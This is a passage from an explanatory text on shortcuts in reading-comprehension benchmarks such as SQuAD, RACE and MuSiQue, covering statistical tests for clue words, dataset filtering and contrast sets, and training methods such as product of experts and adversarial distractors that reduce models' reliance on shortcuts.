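UnifiedQA lost 47 points and the other models lost 15. About a third of the extra difficulty therefore carried over to models not used in the selection. The rest was specific to UnifiedQA, so a designer who reported only its score would exaggerate the improvement.

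Writers also learned which questions usually worked. The hard questions included more that began with "how many" and more generic ones, such as "Which of the following is correct?" Bartolo and colleagues found greater variety in their questions, with fewer that asked "when" and more that asked "where" or "why". Answer format may explain the difference, since a writer can ask a generic question about any passage if the answers are multiple choice, but not if the answer has to be a span of text. Sugawara and colleagues advise choosing varied passages, because stories tend to produce questions about time and place, and technical texts produce questions about logic.

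### Testing whether single words predict the answer

Writers' habits also affect how often individual words appear with particular answers, as with "never" in SQuAD 2.0. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) propose a test for these patterns. They argue that in a test of language understanding, no single word should predict the answer, because meaning depends on how words combine. "Amazing" usually appears in favourable film reviews, but a competent reader doesn't call a review favourable just because it contains that word.

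The test compares how often a word occurs with a given answer to how often it would if it carried no information:

z = (p̂ − p₀) ÷ √(p₀ × (1 − p₀) ÷ n)

Here n is the number of items that contain the word, p̂ is the share of those items with the given answer, and p₀ is the share expected if the word were unrelated to the answer.

Suppose that 400 yes-or-no questions contain the word "first" and that the answer to 230 of them is yes. Then p̂ is 0.575 and p₀ is 0.5. The denominator is √(0.25 ÷ 400), or 0.025, so z is 0.075 ÷ 0.025, or 3. For a single word chosen in advance, a z of 3 or more would occur by chance about once in 740 tries.

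A benchmark contains thousands of words, though, and some will reach a z of 3 by luck. Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words from SNLI, a sentence-inference dataset, and set the threshold at a z of about 5 to keep the chance of any false alarm to at most 1 percent. At that threshold, if 400 questions contained "first", 250 of them would need the answer yes for the word to count as a clue.

The same imbalance is easier to detect in a larger benchmark. If 57.5 percent of the answers are yes, z is only 0.9 with 40 questions but 9.5 with 4,000. Collecting more questions in the same way doesn't remove the imbalance. If writers would naturally produce equal numbers of yes and no questions containing "first", but discard a fraction r of the no questions because they sound odd, the share of yes answers is 1 ÷ (2 − r), whatever the size of the benchmark. Discarding 26 percent of the no questions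 raises that share to 57.5 percent.

For SQuAD 2.0, the natural value of p₀ is one-third, the share of training questions that are unanswerable. Sen and Saffari found that 89 percent of questions containing "never" were unanswerable. If there were 400 such questions, z would be about 24.

A high z doesn't always indicate a fault. Gardner and colleagues also tested the task of deciding which word a phrase belongs to. In "We ate spaghetti with forks", the phrase "with forks" belongs to "ate", but in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs", "with meatballs" belongs to "spaghetti". After the verb "have", a phrase beginning with "of" almost never belongs to the verb, because of English grammar rather than the writers' habits. Similarly, "when" in a factoid question should predict that the answer is a time.

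A benchmark can have a low z for every word and still be solvable by a matching program, because the test, like a partial-input test, misses word overlap. The test also needs a fixed set of possible answers, such as yes and no, so it can't be applied directly to answers copied from a passage.

### Removing easy questions automatically

A designer can also let people write questions freely and delete the easy ones afterwards. AFLite, a filter from 2020, trains many simple classifiers on random parts of a dataset and tests each one on the rest. It then removes the items that the classifiers most often get right in these tests, and repeats the process.

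Gardner and colleagues checked a related filter, which keeps the SNLI examples that are ambiguous for a model. Far fewer words predicted the label in those examples than in a random SNLI sample of the same size. The sizes had to match because a smaller dataset would have produced fewer high values of z even without filtering.

They still find it unsatisfying to discard a whole example because of one word. In SNLI, "nobody" almost always occurs with one label, so a thorough filter could remove nearly every example containing the word. The benchmark would then no longer test whether a model understands it.

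The other objection is that a filter removes only the questions its own models can easily answer. HellaSwag used a model to filter its items, yet Chandak's group trained a classifier that picked the right ending for most items from the options alone. The filters for Who-did-What and MuSiQue also missed some easy questions.

### Making small edits that change the answer

A contrast set keeps the original item and adds slightly altered versions, usually with different answers. The two passages about the Tarnbeck Bridge, which give different opening dates, are an example. A program that relies on the words the two passages share will get at least one of them wrong. Researchers can therefore require a model to answer every version correctly before they count it as right.

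*CONDAQA* (2022) applies the idea to negation. Crowdworkers wrote questions about what a negated statement in a Wikipedia passage implies, and answered them for the original passage and edited versions of it. The dataset contains 14,182 questions.

Simple edits can expose a large weakness, as when Sen and Saffari negated questions. Gardner and colleagues report that an earlier study found low consistency across edited versions of sentences like the one about spaghetti. They suggest this could be because models rely on particular pairs of words.

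The edits can introduce a new bias, depending on how often they change the answer. Of the 400 questions containing "first", 57.5 percent have the answer "yes". If editors leave that word in place and reverse the answers to half of these questions, chosen without regard to the original answer, the share of "yes" answers becomes 0.5 × 57.5 + 0.5 × 42.5, or 50 percent. If they reverse every answer, the share becomes 42.5 percent, and "first" predicts "no" as well as it previously predicted "yes".

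Gardner and colleagues found this pattern in two sets of edits. In BoolQ, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions, edits involving a typical word changed the answer 43 percent of the time, and almost no word in the edited questions still predicted the answer. In film reviews, editors reversed the verdict every time, and the edited reviews had about as many clue words as the originals. The target of one-half depends on the assumption that editors choose words and answers independently. People don't, so Gardner and colleagues treat the target as a guideline. They recommend running the single-word test during editing.

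### Is difficulty the right goal?

Dunietz and colleagues object to most of these repairs. They agree that questions answerable from word cues are poor tests, but only because a system that can answer them may still be useless for real tasks. They argue that making the questions harder doesn't make them more useful, and compare it to training as a sprinter by copying whichever gym exercises look hard.

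They also complain that question writers ask about what interests people and skip what seems obvious. In one example, a dog called Rover runs outside, feels the rain, barks and runs back in. Few people would think to ask where Rover was when he barked, but a system that can't answer has not understood the story. Adding more difficult questions won't fill that gap, and neither will using search queries as questions, because they cover only a small part of each text.

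They propose that designers first list what a reader must grasp and then write questions to cover the list. For stories, their template has four parts:

- **Space:** where people and things are throughout the story
- **Time:** what happens, and in what order
- **Cause:** how events and conditions lead to later ones
- **Motive:** how people's beliefs, wishes and feelings lead to their actions

A question about cause or motive always involves a comparison. "Why did Rover come in?" means "Why did he come in instead of staying out?" A full answer would mention that it was raining, that things outside get wet in the rain, and that most dogs dislike getting wet.

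In a pilot, the team wrote 201 multiple-choice questions about two stories from RACE, the collection of English exams. XLNet, a network from 2019, had scored about 82 percent on RACE's own questions. It scored 37 percent on the new ones, compared with 96 percent for people and 15 percent for guessing. The team had worded each question in at least two ways. When XLNet had to get every version of a question right, its score fell to 20 percent, while people still scored 93 percent.

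The pilot is evidence that a high RACE score didn't guarantee an understanding of these stories, but it can't show how much of the drop came from the template. The wrong options deliberately reused words from the passage, which would mislead a word-matching model whatever the questions were about. The pilot also used only two stories, so its sampling problem is worse than that of ParallelQA, which used 15 pairs of texts.

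Such tests also take a lot of work and are narrow, as Dunietz and colleagues largely concede. The guidelines had to be revised repeatedly for five annotators to describe 12 stories, and the annotators still disagreed about how much detail to include. Free-form answers avoid the clues in multiple-choice options, but people would have to grade them, at least at first. The template covers only stories and leaves out their message and most questions that involve counting.

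The objection is weaker for factoid questions. Dunietz and colleagues accept that existing tests may be good enough for a chatbot that looks up answers in product documentation. A designer of a factoid benchmark could still follow their advice with a much shorter list. The list might include telling which of two dates goes with which event, or noticing that a planned opening never took place.

Sugawara and colleagues emphasise that difficulty is also useful for comparing strong systems, because researchers can't distinguish between them if they all score near the maximum.

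The MuSiQue questions that Tao's group rebuilt in 2026 come closer to testing the stated requirement that a model should need the evidence for each step. The competing chains of facts in these questions supply plausible wrong answers, as crowdworkers did for SQuAD 2.0. The necessity rate rose far more than accuracy fell, so the drop in accuracy alone understates the effect of the repair.

Those models had not trained on the rebuilt questions. A model trained on them might learn to spot the false chain without following the true one, if the competing chains have a recognisable pattern. The one-paragraph program from Min's group adapted to harder distractors on HotpotQA in a similar way.

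## Training models to rely less on shortcuts

The networks of 2017 and 2018 learned from SQuAD's training questions to match words. Repairing a benchmark helps only the models that train on the repaired version, so researchers have also looked for ways to train a model on flawed questions without teaching it the shortcut.

### Why training favours shortcuts

Training adjusts a network in many small steps, each reducing its errors on a few questions. A rule that works for most questions removes many errors quickly, even if it is not the rule the designers intended.

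To measure this, Lai, Zhang and colleagues made an easy and a hard version of thousands of SQuAD questions for *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?* (2021). In one of their two datasets, the shortcut is to pick something of the right type, such as a date for a "when" question. They reworded each question by machine translation so that it shared few words with the answer sentence. For the easy version, they also deleted the other sentences that mentioned something of the right type. One question is when Luther graduated. In the full passage, he enters university in 1501 and receives his master's degree in 1506, so a reader has to connect "graduate" with the degree. In the easy version, 1506 is the only date left.

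BiDAF had an F1 of 69 on the hard questions after training only on hard ones, and 55 when 90 percent of its training questions were easy. Lai and colleagues conclude that a high proportion of easy questions keeps a model from learning to recognise paraphrases. Part of the drop may simply be due to having fewer hard questions to learn from, since the training set stayed at about 6,300 questions and only about 630 of them were hard in the 90 percent case.

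The shortcut was also quicker to learn. BERT reached an F1 of 90 on its training questions after 250 steps with the easy version and 350 with the hard one. When BiDAF trained on a mixture, its score on easy questions rose first. With 90 percent easy questions, its score on hard questions barely improved after that, probably because too few training errors remained for it to learn a better rule. With only 10 percent easy questions, the gap between the two scores peaked at 27 points and then narrowed to 24.

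### Which shortcuts models prefer

Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, compared word matching and answer type with a cruder rule, taking the answer from the first sentence. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on questions where all three rules worked, then tested them on questions where only one did. On both SQuAD and Natural Questions, the models did best where only the first-sentence rule worked, although they had also partly learned the other two.

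The researchers then varied the share of training questions on which a given shortcut fails. Once that share reached 70 percent, BERT did equally well on questions with and without the position shortcut. On RACE, the collection of English exams, the share needed was 80 percent for relying on a telltale word in the options and 90 percent for choosing the option with the most shared words.

On SQuAD, almost no mix of training questions closed the gap between questions that word matching or answer type can solve and those they can't. Shinoda and colleagues conclude that changing the mix is not enough to counter these two shortcuts, which are the ones a matching program uses. The remaining gap may overstate how much models rely on shortcuts, because questions that matching can answer tend to be easier anyway.

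### An extreme case of position bias

Answer position is a convenient shortcut to study because a program can locate each answer exactly. About a third of SQuAD's training questions have their answer in the first sentence of the passage. *Look at the First Sentence* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2020) trained BERT on only those 28,263 questions. The model's F1 on new questions was 85.8 when the answer was in the first sentence and 12.1 when it was anywhere else, which gave 37.5 overall. A copy trained on the same number of randomly chosen questions scored 85.1 overall.

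A model could learn to answer questions from the first-sentence examples. When Ko and colleagues shuffled the sentences in the training passages, so that the answers appeared in different positions, F1 recovered to 81.9. They don't recommend shuffling as a general remedy, because a model trained on scrambled text can't learn to connect sentences.

This training set was built to be as skewed as possible. When BERT was trained on all of SQuAD, it scored 88.7 when the answer was in the first sentence and 88.6 when it was elsewhere, so the full training set produced no visible position bias.

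### Training alongside a shallow model

In *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019) use two models to correct for a shortcut. They first build a deliberately shallow model that can use only the shortcut. They then train the main model alongside it, scoring the two models' combined answer instead of the main model's own. After training, they discard the shallow model and use the main one alone.

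The simplest way to combine the models is a product of experts. For each possible answer a, it multiplies the main model's probability, p, by the shallow model's, b, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

combined(a) = p(a) × b(a) ÷ (sum of p × b over all possible answers)

In the Tarnbeck Bridge passage, the bridge was due to open in 1932, but floods delayed it until 1934. Suppose the shallow model gives 1932 a probability of 0.8 and 1934 a probability of 0.2, while the main model gives each 0.5. The products are 0.4 and 0.1, which normalize to combined probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2.

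How strongly training pushes the main model towards the right answer depends on how much probability the combination gives to wrong ones. Here the right answer is 1934, so the push is 0.8, compared with 0.5 if the main model were training alone. On a passage where 1932 is right, the push would be only 0.2. The main model therefore learns more from questions the shallow model gets wrong and less from the others, which effectively shrinks the training set, as Clark and colleagues acknowledge.

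The plain product gives the shallow model the same weight on every question. In a variant called learned mixing, the main model also learns to set that weight, g, for each question, and b is raised to the power g. If g is 0, the shallow model has no influence. If g is 2, its 4-to-1 odds in favor of 1932 become 16 to 1.

Ko and colleagues used this method to correct the BERT model that had been trained only on examples with the answer in the first sentence. Their shallow model was a rule that favours the first sentence. The table shows F1 scores by answer position.

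| Correction | First sentence | Elsewhere | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.8 | 12.1 | 37.5 |
| Product of experts | 87.1 | 18.7 | 42.2 |
| Learned mixing | 85.2 | 79.8 | 81.6 |

The plain product probably had little effect because the rule was too weak. It gave a word in the first sentence only about 2.7 times the weight of a word elsewhere, even though every training answer was in the first sentence. With learned mixing, g averaged 7.4, which raised that ratio to more than 1,600.

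The recovery was less complete on other benchmarks. When BERT was trained only on NewsQA examples with answers in the first sentence, learned mixing raised its F1 from 28.0 to 44.5, compared with 69.9 after training on the full set.

### Results on distractors

A shallow model that captures word overlap is harder to build. For SQuAD, Clark and colleagues used one that scores each sentence by its TF-IDF similarity to the question. They then tested an updated version of BiDAF on Jia and Liang's distractors. The table shows F1 scores.

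| Correction | AddSent | AddOneSent | Ordinary SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5 | 53.9 | 80.6 |
| Product of experts | 47.2 | 57.7 | 78.6 |
| Learned mixing | 42.3 | 53.5 | 80.4 |
| Learned mixing with a penalty | 51.8 | 60.7 | 75.9 |

Learned mixing alone didn't help because the main model learned to give the shallow one little weight, with g averaging 0.13. The penalty in the last row discourages this, and g rose to 5.16 when it was added.

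The 9-point gain on AddSent probably overstates how much the method helps. Clark and colleagues tuned the strength of the penalty on the test questions themselves because they had no similar set to use. They also made the shallow model ignore numbers and pronouns, because the distractors never repeat those from the question. Without that adjustment, the AddSent score was 48.3. *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* (Ho, Meissner and colleagues, 2022) lists the lack of public test sets for shortcuts as a main concern for this research.

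The same method can reduce a model's reliance on answer type. Clark and colleagues removed all questions about places from TriviaQA's training set, so that a model could learn that place names are rarely right, and then tested it on questions about places. Training with a shallow model that used only the types of names in the passage raised exact match on these questions from 41.2 to 47.8, but lowered it by 1.5 points on ordinary TriviaQA questions.

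### Training on distractors

A more direct remedy is to add distractors to the training passages. When Jia and Liang did this, BiDAF's F1 on AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4. But when they moved the test distractors from the end of the passage to the beginning and used different false answers, the retrained model scored 39.2, hardly better than the 34.3 without the extra training. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject a short list of false answers.

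Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, tried to prevent this by varying the training distractors. They inserted each one at a random point and drew its false answer from all SQuAD answers of the same type. The table shows F1 scores for a network stronger than BiDAF.

| Training set | Ordinary SQuAD | Distractor at end (AddSent) | At start | At random point | At start, new false answers |
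|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 84.7 | 42.5 | 41.5 | 40.5 | 42.0 |
| With AddSent distractors | 83.8 | 79.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 46.9 |
| With varied distractors | 83.5 | 77.0 | 77.5 | 76.0 | 77.1 |

Varying the position of the distractors mattered most. A model trained with distractors at random points, but the original short list of false answers, still scored 73.7 on the test in the last column.

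All of these test distractors were made by altering the question and inserting a false answer. The table therefore shows that the gain carries over to new positions and new false answers, but not whether it would carry over to distractors written another way.

Training on distractors raised the AddSent score much more than the shallow model did, and it lowered the score on ordinary SQuAD by only about 1 point instead of nearly 5. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different networks. Training on distractors also requires knowing roughly what they will look like, whereas the shallow model requires knowing only the shortcut. Clark and colleagues avoided training on distractors for that reason, pointing out that a model can easily do well on such a test after training on similar examples.

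Training on edited examples has a similar limit. Longpre's group added altered passages to a model's training data, then tested the model on passages with the same kind of alteration.

### Checking that the shortcut is gone

Researchers often judge a correction for shortcut use by the model's score on a different dataset. Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2023) show in *Think Twice* that this can mislead. For each of several shortcuts, they split SQuAD's questions by whether the shortcut works and measured how much better BERT did on the questions where it does, before and after applying three corrections.

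Only the simplest correction, repeating training questions from the smaller group until the two groups are the same size, consistently reduced BERT's reliance on shortcuts. Learned mixing produced the largest average reduction, but it lowered F1 on three other datasets by an average of 5.3 points. A third method, which makes the model less confident on questions a shallow model can answer, raised those scores by an average of 2.3 points. When Mikula and colleagues used this method against the shortcut of choosing answers close to the question's words, F1 on Natural Questions rose by 7.5 points, but BERT's reliance on that shortcut increased slightly.

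Testing a model on other datasets can fail to reveal a shortcut, because the shortcut may work on those datasets too. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, a RoBERTa model trained on TriviaQA lost an average of 15.3 percent of its accuracy on SQuAD questions where a shortcut failed, compared with 3.2 percent for one trained on SQuAD. Ranking SQuAD-trained models by their scores on Natural Questions gave almost no indication of how much they relied on shortcuts. It is safer to test for the shortcut directly, as Mikula and colleagues did.

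### Language models that only receive a prompt

People who prompt a finished language model don't train it on the benchmark, so they can't apply the shallow-model correction themselves. A model can also rely on a benchmark's shortcuts even if it was never trained on that benchmark. Mikula and colleagues prompted two models from 2022 and found that T0, whose training excluded SQuAD, relied on SQuAD's shortcuts more than the networks trained on SQuAD did. Flan-T5, whose training included SQuAD and more than 1,800 other tasks, relied on them almost as little as people did.

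The evidence from 2026 comes mostly from other tasks. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found that prompted models still benefit from the clues in MNLI. They also put five worked examples with the nouns removed into the prompt, which is the closest equivalent to training on such text, but this didn't help the models cope with missing nouns.

Lee and colleagues tried several ways to make language models resist misleading documents. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B, a small model, with look-alike documents added to the input. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

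| Remedy | MultihopRAG | MuSiQue | Average of 11 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0 | 17.5 | 24.6 |
| Changed prompt | 31.0 | 22.0 | 25.0 |
| Fine-tuning on examples with distractors | 26.0 | 16.2 | 16.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, reward for right answers | 28.0 | 22.4 | 31.5 |
| The same, plus a reward for finding the helpful text | 32.0 | 20.5 | 33.4 |

The last method has the best average, but most of its improvement comes from tasks other than answering questions from documents. It gained only 3 points each on MultihopRAG and MuSiQue. The model without this training scored 73.8 and 60.4 when random documents replaced the look-alikes, so the method recovered very little of the accuracy lost to the look-alikes. Larger models might respond better to the same training.

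### The benchmark stays the same

Training a model to rely less on shortcuts does not fix the benchmark. The bag-of-words program from Weissenborn's group will still have an F1 of 56 on SQuAD however well later models read, so SQuAD will still be a poor way to distinguish reading from matching. It can even favour the model that reads worse, since the correction that helped Clark's model most against distractors lowered its ordinary SQuAD score from 80.6 to 75.9.
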